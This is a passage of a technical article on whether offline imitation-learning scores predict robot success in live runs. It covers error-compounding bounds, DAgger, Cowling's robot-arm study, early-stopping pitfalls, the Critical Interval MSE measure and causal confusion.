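An error rate of 1% can therefore lower the success rate by at most 20 percentage points over 20 steps. Over 100 steps, the bound is 100 points, so it no longer limits the possible loss. The bound is also 100 points for imitator A, whose success rate does fall by that much.

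### Checking the imitator on its own states

The quadratic bound is pessimistic if the imitator can recover. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes this with a *recoverability* parameter μ, the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In driving, μ is low if the worst possible mistake is drifting slightly out of lane and high if it is going off a cliff.

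To benefit from a low μ, the imitator has to learn what to do after its own mistakes, which recordings of a skilled demonstrator rarely show. *DAgger* (data aggregation) is a training method that supplies the missing examples. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarises it, researchers run the imitator, ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each state the imitator reached, add those answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

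The same answers provide a measurement that an offline score cannot, namely the imitator's error rate on the states it actually reaches. If this rate is ε<sub>own</sub>, then

$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;\mu H\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

because the imitator makes Hε<sub>own</sub> errors per run on average and each costs at most μ. When μ does not depend on the length of the task, the loss grows in proportion to H rather than H².

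The error rate is of little use without knowing how much harm each error does. In a live run, imitator A agrees with the demonstrator on three of the four squares it visits before it reaches the pit, an accuracy of 75%. If the demonstrator would always go right where possible on imitator B's route, B agrees with it on only five of ten squares, an accuracy of 50%, but B is the imitator that reaches the goal.

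DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available during training and can say what they would do in situations the learner got into. This is easy for a program but harder for a person who has to give steering commands for a car that does not respond to them.

### Distances between whole runs

Another approach compares the two policies' probabilities for whole trajectories. Let P(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory τ, and Q(τ) the probability that the imitator does. The total variation distance, used earlier for single choices, is half the sum of |P(τ) − Q(τ)| over all trajectories.

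The difference in success between the two policies cannot exceed this distance. Their success rates are the total probabilities they give to the set S of successful trajectories, so

$$J_P-J_Q=\sum_{\tau\in S}\bigl(P(\tau)-Q(\tau)\bigr)\;\le\sum_{\tau:\,P(\tau)>Q(\tau)}\bigl(P(\tau)-Q(\tau)\bigr)=\tfrac12\sum_\tau|P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|$$

J is a policy's success rate. The inequality holds because the second sum keeps only the positive differences. The last step holds because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction.

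If an imitator's distance from the demonstrator is small, their success rates must be similar, but the rates can still be similar when the distance is large. Imitators A and B never produce the demonstrator's route, so both are at the maximum distance of 1 from the demonstrator, yet B always succeeds.

Small differences also add up over a run. The driver from earlier passes obstacles on the left 70% of the time, and one of the models gave "left" a probability of 99%. The total variation distance between them is 0.29 for one obstacle and 0.88 for ten independent obstacles, even though both may reach their destination every time.

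Evaluators usually cannot compute this distance directly, because they cannot list every trajectory a robot might take, but they can bound it using log loss. The KL divergence between the trajectory distributions is the sum of the model's excess log loss at each step, because the environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that sum. With an excess of 0.001 nats per step, the two success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points over 20 steps and 20 points over 80 steps.

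### A guarantee that does not worsen with length

Foster and colleagues used trajectory distances to revisit the belief that behavioural cloning must get worse as tasks get longer. They studied cloning with log loss, which picks the policy under which the recorded demonstrations are most probable. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

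which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. Suppose the training procedure chooses among |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own, using n independent demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If the demonstrator is also deterministic, the lost reward is at most 4R·D², where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. Combining the two steps, with a small adjustment to the constants, gives

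$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

For a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.034. R is 1 for a success rate, so the second formula converts this distance into a loss of at most 14 percentage points. Neither formula includes H, so the guarantee is the same for a task of ten steps as for one of a thousand.

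The key step in the proof is that the probability of the two policies disagreeing at least once in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because both are in the same states until they first disagree. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the imitator behaves in unfamiliar states. It counts any run with a disagreement as a possible total loss and shows that such runs are rare.

Log loss suits this argument because it adds up over a run. The total log loss on a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator would reproduce every step when sampling its actions. If the demonstrator is deterministic and always succeeds, an imitator with an average log loss of ℓ per step over H steps therefore succeeds with probability at least e<sup>−Hℓ</sup>. With a log loss of 0.005 nats per step over 20 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

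These findings are consistent with the calculation at the start of the section, where a model with a fixed 95% accuracy has less chance of a perfect run as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues' result is about how well training works. Longer demonstrations contain more actions to learn from, and under their assumptions this offsets the extra opportunities for error. If errors were independent, a loss of 14 points would correspond to a per-action accuracy of about 99.2% over 20 steps and 99.8% over 100 steps.

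The assumptions are demanding:

- **The candidates include the demonstrator's policy.** A robot with one camera may be unable to represent the policy of a person who can see the whole room.
- **The demonstrator is deterministic.** For a demonstrator whose actions vary, the loss of success is at most D rather than a multiple of D². In the example, that is 18 points instead of 14. The gap widens with more data, because D shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. With 100,000 demonstrations, the limits are 1.8 points and 0.14 points.
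- **The total reward does not grow with length.** This is true of success and failure. If the demonstrator can earn up to 1 point at every step, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the task.
- **The imitator uses the same policy at every step.** If it has to learn a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows with H, and the bound does too.

A million candidates is also very few compared with the number of possible settings of a neural network. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, the formula gives a bound of over 80,000, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Such a network may be far easier to train than the number of settings implies, but the formula is still better for understanding how error depends on length than for certifying a particular robot.

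Foster and colleagues tested imitators with the same network design as their demonstrators, so that each imitator could represent its demonstrator's policy. They adjusted the rewards so that longer runs did not produce more reward. Longer runs did not increase the imitator's loss for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game BeamRider, but they did for a task of closing open brackets in the right order. Longer strings of brackets needed a more complex policy, which was harder to learn.

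If the assumptions hold, DAgger cannot improve on this result in general. Foster and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can reduce the worst-case loss by more than a constant factor, even if it can question the demonstrator. They still expect such questions to help in practice, where the assumptions often fail.

### When the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied settings where no candidate policy matches the demonstrator exactly. They found cases in which the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator, but training with log loss produces one whose squared distance grows in proportion to Hε², where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a constant. Any training method that adds up a separate loss for each step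 has this weakness in the worst case. The dependence on length returns even with unlimited data.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on simulated walking tasks in which imitators learned from experts that had more information than they did. The loss grew strongly with the length of the run under behavioural cloning, and less so under DAgger. The paper contrasts this with Foster and colleagues' results on similar tasks and concludes that an imitator's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data. A demonstrator who could see or remember something that the imitator cannot is a practical warning sign for an evaluator.

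A demonstrator's random slips cause a different problem, because they can leave few long demonstrations free of slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that at each step the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and a noise policy with probability η. For a learner that has only recordings, the number of demonstrations needed to perform as well as the good policy grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)<sup>H</sup>, where H is the number of steps in the task. With a 5% slip rate, only 36% of 20-step demonstrations and 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no slips. A learner avoids this exponential growth if it can ask the same demonstrator what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, because it can keep collecting answers in those states.

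If the model is meant to predict this demonstrator's actions, including slips, it should learn the noisy policy. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for varying demonstrators then applies.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

For robots, the outlook can be much worse than the quadratic bound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems that look easy. The demonstrator is deterministic, its actions change smoothly with the state, and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly. A learner can achieve a small action error ε on the demonstrator's states. But if its policy is also smooth and simple, there is always a problem in the family for which its extra cost in live runs is at least proportional to

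$$1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon$$

until the cost reaches a cap that does not depend on ε. The factor 1.05<sup>H</sup> is about 2.7 for 20 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. It does not matter whether the learner used behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning or a method that also knows the costs, as long as it learned only from the recordings.

A simplified version of the argument uses a single number x, the distance from the demonstrator's path. Without control, each step changes x to either ρx or −ρx, where ρ is slightly more than 1. The learner cannot tell which from the recordings, because the demonstrator never leaves the path. Near the path, any smooth policy approximately adds a correction kx, for some number k. The next distance is (ρ + k)x in one case and (−ρ + k)x in the other. A correction that reduces the error in one case increases it in the other, so whatever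 k the learner picks, the distance grows by a factor of at least ρ per step in at least one case. With ρ = 1.05, an initial error of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

This simplified version drifts away even when left alone. The full construction has more dimensions and settles down when left alone, but matching the demonstrator's actions on the recorded states makes it unstable. In simulations, purely random actions therefore did better than every learned policy. During one training run, the imitator's loss on held-out demonstrations fell while its cost in live runs rose, so the version with the best offline score would have been one of the worst in live runs.

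This result is compatible with Foster and colleagues' guarantee because the guarantee requires the imitator to reproduce most runs exactly, or at least to give them substantial probability. That is possible with a limited set of actions, such as moves on a grid. With continuous actions, a learner that steers at 10.01 degrees has not matched a demonstrator that steers at 10 degrees. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner's average distance from the demonstrator's actions can shrink towards zero while the share of exact matches stays at zero. When two deterministic policies never match exactly, the total variation and Hellinger distances between them are at their maximum, so guarantees based on those distances give no useful bound. Rounding actions to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can then grow in the same way.

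The exponential result describes the worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its imitator did not get worse as the runs got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator corrects disturbances and the recordings cover a sufficiently wide spread of states around its usual path. Knowing how the system responds to actions also helps, because the learner can then rule out unstable policies. But if the system is unstable without control and the learner does not know how it responds, exponential growth can be unavoidable for every method that uses only recordings.

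More complex policies can also avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues got better results from *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, and from *action chunking*, in which the robot predicts several actions and carries them all out before looking at the state again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives one reason. In smooth, deterministic systems, error can grow as 2<sup>H</sup> over H steps in the worst case. If the robot instead acts in chunks of k actions that the learner predicts well, error grows at most roughly as (k + 1)<sup>H/k</sup>. Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the growth factor from about a million to 1,296. A policy that chooses one action at a time but bases it on an earlier state gets the same reduction. In this analysis, the benefit therefore comes from reacting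 to older states, which keeps each new error from immediately affecting the next action.

### A bound with several valid actions

The bounds so far treat every disagreement as an error. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a project that trains models to operate websites and phones, prove one that gives credit for other valid actions:

$$J\;\ge\;1-H\cdot C\cdot(1-M-\eta)$$

- J is the probability that the model completes the task in a live run.
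- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the offline score, the average probability that the model gives to the recorded action in recorded states.
- η is the average probability that it gives to other valid actions in those states. (This η is unrelated to the slip rate above.)
- C measures how far the model's state distribution differs from the recordings. For each state and each step of a run, the evaluator divides the probability that the model is in that state at that step by the state's share of the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

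The bracketed term is the probability of an invalid action in a recorded state. In a live run, the probability at any one step is at most C times as large, and summing this limit over H steps gives an upper limit on the probability that the run contains an invalid action. Yang and colleagues assume that a run can fail only if it contains an invalid action, and that the model never reaches a state absent from the recordings.

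With H = 10, C = 1.5, M = 0.90 and η = 0.08, the model takes an invalid action 2% of the time, and the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 70%. If η is zero instead, the formula gives −50%, which guarantees nothing. The offline score is 90% in both cases. A model with a higher offline score can also have a weaker guarantee, as with M = 0.95 and η = 0, where the bound is only 25%.

Measuring η requires identifying the other valid actions in each state, as AgentNetBench does with its hand-written alternatives. C is harder to estimate, and 1.5 is optimistic for many tasks. In the grid example, each of the ten recorded squares makes up a tenth of the recordings, but at each step the demonstrator is certain to be in one particular square, so C is 10 even for the demonstrator. With C = 10, H = 10 and a 2% rate of invalid actions, the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet a direct count shows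 that if a model stays on valid recorded routes until its first invalid action, and has a 2% chance of one at each step, it succeeds at least 80% of the time.

The theorem does not apply to imitator B, because B succeeds by a route that is not in the recordings. Yang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to argue that training should keep a model close to its starting policy, which limits C and stops the model from shifting towards valid actions that earn no credit in the offline score.

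### Imitators weaker than the demonstrator

Sometimes the imitator cannot physically do what the demonstrator does. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a person who stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

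The distances from this section show how this happens:

| | Always knocks the blocks over | Stacks slowly 95% of the time, knocks over 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0% | 95% |
| Chance of doing the same as the person | 5% | 0.25% |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.55 | 1.90 |

The useless robot scores better on two measures and ties on the third. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's is also lower for it, at 3.0 nats. This divergence is infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Log loss on the person's behaviour is infinite for both robots, since neither can stack the blocks in three seconds.

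Christiano disputes the idea that an imitator is safe because it never does anything its user would not do. Whenever the most useful robot in this example succeeds, it does something the user never does. He argues that machines will nearly always be weaker than people in some respects, even if they are stronger in others, so an evaluator cannot assume a system is safe just because it was trained to imitate.

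One reply is to record the person operating the robot by remote control. The demonstrations then contain only motions the robot's body can perform, and the person would also stack slowly. Christiano suggests using remote control to define what a person would do in the AI's position. Remote control removes the difference in speed but not differences in skill, since the person may still control the robot better than the model can.

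Another reply is that the problem shrinks as models improve, because a good enough predictor will learn everything the demonstrator does that the model is able to do. This is plausible for stacking blocks, but it is less reassuring about the period before the model is good enough, or about demonstrators that keep improving, such as a person assisted by other AI systems.

An evaluator can also compare outcomes instead of motions. If the only recorded categories are "stacked" and "knocked over", the slow robot matches the person perfectly. But someone has to decide that speed does not matter, and speed might matter for a robot on a moving assembly line. Christiano similarly proposes training the system to maximise either the goal inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's judgement of how well it reproduced the intended behaviour, although he notes that maximisation has its own safety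 problems.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Even if they are right, an imitator could still be incompetent. The robot in the block-stacking example could score well on resemblance and still knock over the blocks every time.

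## Checking offline scores against trials on robots

A policy with a low error on recorded behaviour may succeed nearly every time or fail completely, and the bounds in the previous section are too loose to predict which will happen on a particular robot. To check whether an offline score can replace some live runs, an evaluator has to measure a set of policies both offline and in live runs.

### How to validate an offline score

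The policies used to check an offline score should differ in the same ways as the candidates it will later be used to compare. If the score will be used to choose between types of model, for example, the set of policies has to include several types. The evaluator scores every policy on the same held-out demonstrations and measures its success rate in live runs.

*Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ, measures how well the two orderings agree. Suppose the evaluator ranks n policies from lowest to highest, once by offline error and once by success rate, and d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between policy i's two ranks. If there are no ties,

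$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect error measure has a ρ of −1, because ranking the policies from lowest to highest error also ranks them from highest to lowest success rate. A ρ near 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated, and a positive ρ means that policies with lower errors tend to have lower success rates.

Someone who only wants to deploy the best policy also needs to know how much success they would lose by trusting the score. This loss is the best policy's success rate minus that of the policy with the lowest error. It is a form of *regret*, the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best available one. Regret can be high even when the correlation is strong. With 20 policies, an error measure could rank the worst policy first and the other 19 in the right order, and ρ would still be −0.71.

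The evaluator should then repeat the analysis within groups of policies trained on the same data. More demonstrations usually lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two are correlated across data sizes even if the error doesn't otherwise predict success. The evaluator already knows how many demonstrations each policy had, so the score is useful only if it improves on predictions made from that number alone. To check this, the evaluator can subtract each group's average from its members' errors and success rates and correlate what remains. The evaluator can also simulate results in which every policy has its group's average success rate, which shows how much correlation the amount of data would produce by itself.

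Noise in measured success rates weakens their correlation with offline scores. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compared 12 pairs of runs of the same policy on the same ten arrangements of objects. Within a pair, the number of successes out of ten differed by two on average, and 40 of the 120 individual outcomes changed. Even a perfect offline score could not match a ranking that changes this much between tests.

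### Four types of policy on one robot arm

Cowling applied this procedure to the ball-sorting arm from the first section, with 82 saved models of four types and 930 live runs. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned only from demonstrations of the task, while SmolVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub> had already trained on recordings from other robots. Cowling trained each type on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, usually several times with different random seeds. Diffusion Policy had two versions, one trained on the original demonstrations and one on copies without the idle seconds at the start.

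More data helped on both measures. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 runs after 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 after 100, and its action error fell by 40% between 12 and 200 demonstrations. The table shows how action error correlated with success for each type:

| Model | All data sizes | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Models trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
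| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The correlations in the first column are no stronger than differences in the amount of data alone would produce, and none in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Action error depended almost entirely on the number of demonstrations. Cowling found that this was because, with more demonstrations, the green ball's held-out positions were closer to its positions in the training data. The typical distance to the nearest training position was 19 mm with 12 demonstrations and 5 mm with 200.

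The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because most models had only ten runs. Success rates among ACT models trained on the same demonstrations differed no more than chance would explain, so comparing those models can't show whether the offline score predicts success. The SmolVLA result is clearer. Four models trained on the same 200 demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, but their action errors differed by only about 1%.

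When different types of model were compared, those with higher action error tended to succeed more often. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90 across the five rows of the table. The original Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs over all data sizes. At 200 demonstrations it succeeded in 2 of 20 runs, against 35 of 40 for ACT, so choosing it over ACT for its lower error would have lowered the success rate by 77.5 percentage points.

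Part of this reversal comes from how Cowling measured the error. The models act in chunks, and Cowling scored each model on the number of actions it carries out per chunk: 24 for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub>, and 100 for ACT. Predictions get worse further into the future, so ACT's error was bound to look high. Only SmolVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub> are directly comparable. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had an error of 4.98 and a success rate of 38%, while π<sub>0.5</sub> had an error of 5.11 and a success rate of 73%.

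These results come from one task on one arm, and another task could give a different ranking. The person who scored the runs knew which model was acting, but a later check against the recordings changed only 27 of 1,340 outcomes, a total that includes runs outside this analysis. The study still shows that the usual offline score can fail badly.

### The arm that never starts

Most of the unexpected failures happened because the robot never left its resting position. This occurred in 106 of 110 runs with the original Diffusion Policy and 94 of 200 with SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π<sub>0.5</sub>.

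The demonstrations begin with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds or about 84 video frames, before the person moves the arm. In nearly all of these frames, the correct prediction is to hold still. A recording continues regardless of what the model predicts, so the model soon receives frames in which the arm is moving. In a live run, a policy that holds still receives almost the same images and joint positions again, so it keeps holding still. A policy scores well on the held-out demonstrations by holding still at the start, and they contain no case in which the arm has waited too long.

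Cowling removed the pause from every demonstration, which cut 17% of the frames, and retrained Diffusion Policy. The retrained models failed to start in 15 of 150 runs and succeeded in 49, compared with 3 successes in 110 runs before trimming. A new model trained on the original demonstrations and tested alongside them failed to start in 9 of 10 runs, so a change in the equipment does not explain the improvement. The retrained models' offline scores looked slightly worse. The scores from before and after trimming are not directly comparable, because trimming also removed the easy idle frames from the held-out demonstrations, but neither set indicated such a large gain.

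The reason only some models froze is less clear. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the typical pause, so their whole target is to stay still for the first frames of most demonstrations. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, and its target usually includes the first movement. But π<sub>0.5</sub> never froze, even though it predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA. Lighting also had an effect. Cowling ran the main tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and the original Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 runs. In brighter light, it started in 16 of 50. Demonstrations recorded in the original light could not have exposed the lighting problem either.

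Offline scores looked more useful when only runs in which the arm started moving were counted. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of these runs and π<sub>0.5</sub> in 73%, as their similar action errors would suggest. Across all SmolVLA models, action error had a correlation of −0.81 with success in started runs, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. The −0.81 may again mostly reflect the amount of data, because success in started runs also rose from 11% to 71% with more demonstrations. Cowling does not compare it with the correlation that the number of demonstrations alone would produce.

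For live tests, Cowling recommends reporting how often the arm starts separately from how often it succeeds after starting. Cowling also suggests that freezing might be tested offline, but has not yet tried this. The evaluator would show the model the opening frames, with the arm at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

### Choosing when to stop training

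Engineers usually save several versions of a model during training. In most of machine learning, they normally keep the version with the lowest *validation loss*, the training penalty computed on held-out data. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), often called robomimic, tested that choice by running every saved version on simulated robots.

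Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss gave poor results. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, that version succeeded in 2.7% of runs, while the best version succeeded in 80.7%. On a task in which two arms pass a hammer, the figures were 0.7% and 64.0%. These tests held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of the study's usual 10%, so a shortage of held-out data is unlikely to explain the gap. The loss was lowest early in training, and the success rate kept rising afterwards even as the loss rose.

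Keeping the last version worked much better than keeping the one with the lowest loss. In a separate set of results on the nut task, the last version succeeded in 74.0% of runs, the lowest-loss version in 7.3%, and the best version in 84.0%. The 84.0% figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, but luck cannot explain the gap between 7% and 74%.

Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a Diffusion Policy tested in simulation. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, the policy's success rate rose from 40% to 63% while its validation loss more than doubled.

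Cowling explains how this can happen. In training, random noise is added to demonstrated action sequences, and Diffusion Policy's network learns to remove it. The loss measures how well the network does this, averaged over small and large amounts of noise. After long training, the network pulls any noisy sequence strongly towards the action sequences it has memorised. The correct sequence for a held-out frame is not among them, so the network often pulls towards a wrong one and the loss rises.

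The robot starts from noise, applies a whole chain of these repairs, and carries out only the result, which is close to a memorised sequence that suits the situation. That result can keep improving while the average repair gets worse. SmolVLA trains in a similar way. In Cowling's experiments, the validation loss of both types of model rose to between two and five times its first recorded value. Their action error stayed roughly level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% with 200. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every run at the first saved version, a tenth of the way through training.

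ACT did not have this problem, because its loss is an action error. The robomimic models were trained differently, to output a probability distribution over actions. During live runs, Mandlekar and colleagues ignored the spread that the models had learned around each likely action, so an error in that spread could raise the loss without changing what the robot did.

Loss on the training demonstrations is even less suitable for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. A model trained on 12 demonstrations fits those 12 almost perfectly but fails on the robot. When Cowling scored every ACT model on the same 12 training demonstrations, higher loss correlated with higher success (+0.86).

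Action error is a better guide than loss for models like Diffusion Policy, but there is little evidence that it shows when best to stop training. Cowling ran only the final version of each model, so we can't tell from that study whether success levelled off when action error did. In Hugging Face's simulated test of ACT, success rose from 53% to 63% between two saved versions while action error changed by only 0.3%.

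### Scoring only the decisive moments

Ordinary action error gives every moment of a demonstration equal weight. When a robot moves a bottle across a table, a path a few centimetres higher than the demonstrator's is usually harmless, but a one-centimetre error while grasping the bottle can make the attempt fail. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures mean squared error (MSE) only in the segments likely to decide the outcome.

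An AI agent finds these segments in the video of each held-out demonstration. It skims the whole video, then examines frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible boundary. Its instructions, which are the same for every task, are to mark the shortest periods in which the robot makes purposeful contact with an object, positions something precisely near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky. The segment for a grasp, for example, begins about 5 cm before contact. If the demonstrator needed several attempts, the agent marks only the last one.

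Huang and colleagues then make two adjustments to the comparison. *Temporal ensembling* averages the model's overlapping predictions for the same moment, as the robot's software does in live runs. *Dynamic time warping* lets a predicted action match a demonstrated action slightly earlier or later, which reduces the penalty for a correct grasp with different timing. The final score is the median squared error over the frames in the marked segments.

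In a simulation test of 27 policies, with 240 live runs for each, the measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. The best policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, succeeded in 53.3% of runs and had the lowest error in the decisive segments. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded in only 10.8% of runs.

One unusually good policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, accounts for much of that difference. Without it, choosing by ordinary error would lose 17.9 points and choosing by the new measure would lose 1.2, so the new measure is still clearly better. Most of the 27 policies were variants of one model, X-VLA, so the test is weaker evidence about comparisons between different types of model.

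Ordinary error pointed the wrong way for five policies that differed only in how much of the training data they had used. The table ranks them on each measure from lowest (1) to highest (5):

| Share of training data | Success rate | Rank by success | Rank by ordinary error | Rank by error in decisive segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 40% | 17.9% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 60% | 17.5% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
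| 80% | 20.0% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 18.8% | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Policies with higher ordinary error mostly succeed more often, when they should succeed less often. Only the 80% and 100% policies break this pattern by swapping places, so the sum of the squared rank differences is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = +0.90. For the new measure, ρ is −0.70, which has the correct sign. The success rates of the four policies with more data are within 2.5 points of each other, too close to rank reliably from 240 runs. But the 20% policy is clearly the worst, and it has the lowest ordinary error and the highest error on the new measure.

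Most of the improvement comes from selecting the segments. Selection alone changes the overall correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while the two adjustments, each used alone, change it to −0.67 and −0.68. The full measure may do slightly worse on new policies, because the settings chosen for both adjustments were also the ones that worked best on these 27. Nearby settings still did better than ordinary error.

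The results on real robots were less consistent. Huang and colleagues compared four policies in eight settings, covering four tasks with either new objects or new surroundings. The new measure ranked the policies in the correct order in four settings, but a random ranking of four policies has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. In six of the eight settings, the same policy scored best on both the new measure and ordinary error. For unplugging a charger in new surroundings, the worst policy scored best on both measures.

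In the charger task and a towel-folding task, different people recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, so a policy could have a high error because it moved like the people who recorded the training demonstrations. Huang and colleagues warn that their measure needs demonstrations in a consistent style. It can also give a misleading score to a policy that succeeds by a method absent from the recordings, and it works better for short tasks than for long ones that depend on planning or memory.

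The measure would not detect Cowling's frozen arms either. It gives no credit for holding still during the opening pause, but every segment it scores begins with the demonstrator's arm already in position, so a policy that would never reach that position by itself can still predict the grasp accurately.

### Relying on the wrong cue

A model can also predict accurately for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model can predict braking by watching the light. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so a model that relies on the light never brakes. *Causal confusion* is this reliance on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not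 cause it.

Imitators are especially prone to relying on the demonstrator's previous action. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) points out that successive actions in demonstrations are so similar that an ordinary imitator learns to copy the last one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and finds it in models that receive a series of past observations, from which they can infer the previous action.

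Cowling's demonstrations show how accurate a policy can look offline when it only copies the previous action. They average 514 frames, of which about 84 come before the first movement. Suppose such a policy predicts only whether the arm is still or moving, by repeating the demonstrator's previous action. Ignoring any later pauses, it is wrong only at the frame where movement begins, so its accuracy is 99.8%. In a live run it repeats its own previous action instead, so the arm never moves. Cowling's models received camera images and joint positions, not earlier actions, but an arm at rest gives much the same cue.

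De Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an extra input. In the video game Pong, they drew the previous action on the screen as a number. The network trained with the number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played. They also cite a simulated driving experiment that showed the same pattern.

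Removing all information about the past is not a general solution. In Mandlekar and colleagues' hammer task, a model with memory succeeded in 71.3% of runs, while a similar model without memory succeeded in 17.3%. An evaluator therefore needs to find out how a model uses its inputs.

Two checks need only recordings. The evaluator can separately score the moments when the demonstrator's action changes, because a rule that repeats the previous action is always wrong there. The evaluator can also edit a suspicious input and see whether the prediction changes. For example, if the dashboard light is switched off in a recorded image, a model that reacts to the pedestrian should still predict braking.

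Finding every misleading cue usually takes information that ordinary demonstrations lack. De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with many subsets of its inputs, then find the right subset by running the policy live or asking the demonstrator questions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to identify inputs the model should ignore. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while performing the task.

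### What an offline score can decide

An offline score is good for finding broken training runs. If one model's action error is far higher than that of others trained the same way, the cause may be a faulty setting or the wrong list of demonstrations. Action error can also show whether a model is still learning from its data. In Cowling's study, Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was the only case where longer training was still reducing the error on held-out demonstrations.

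An evaluator can reasonably use an offline score to choose between similar versions of one model if the score has passed the validation procedure on the same kind of task. Huang and colleagues' measure is the better candidate for short manipulation tasks. The evaluator should still run several of the top-scoring policies on the robot, along with a few low-scoring ones to check whether the score is rejecting good policies. The evaluator should validate the score again if the type of model, the demonstrator or the surroundings change.

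Present evidence does not support using an offline score to choose between different types of model, or between models that differ only in their random seed. An offline score also cannot show that a robot will start moving or recover from its own mistakes, unless someone has built a test for that behaviour and checked it against live runs.

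## Recorded steps and live runs in computer-use agents and driving

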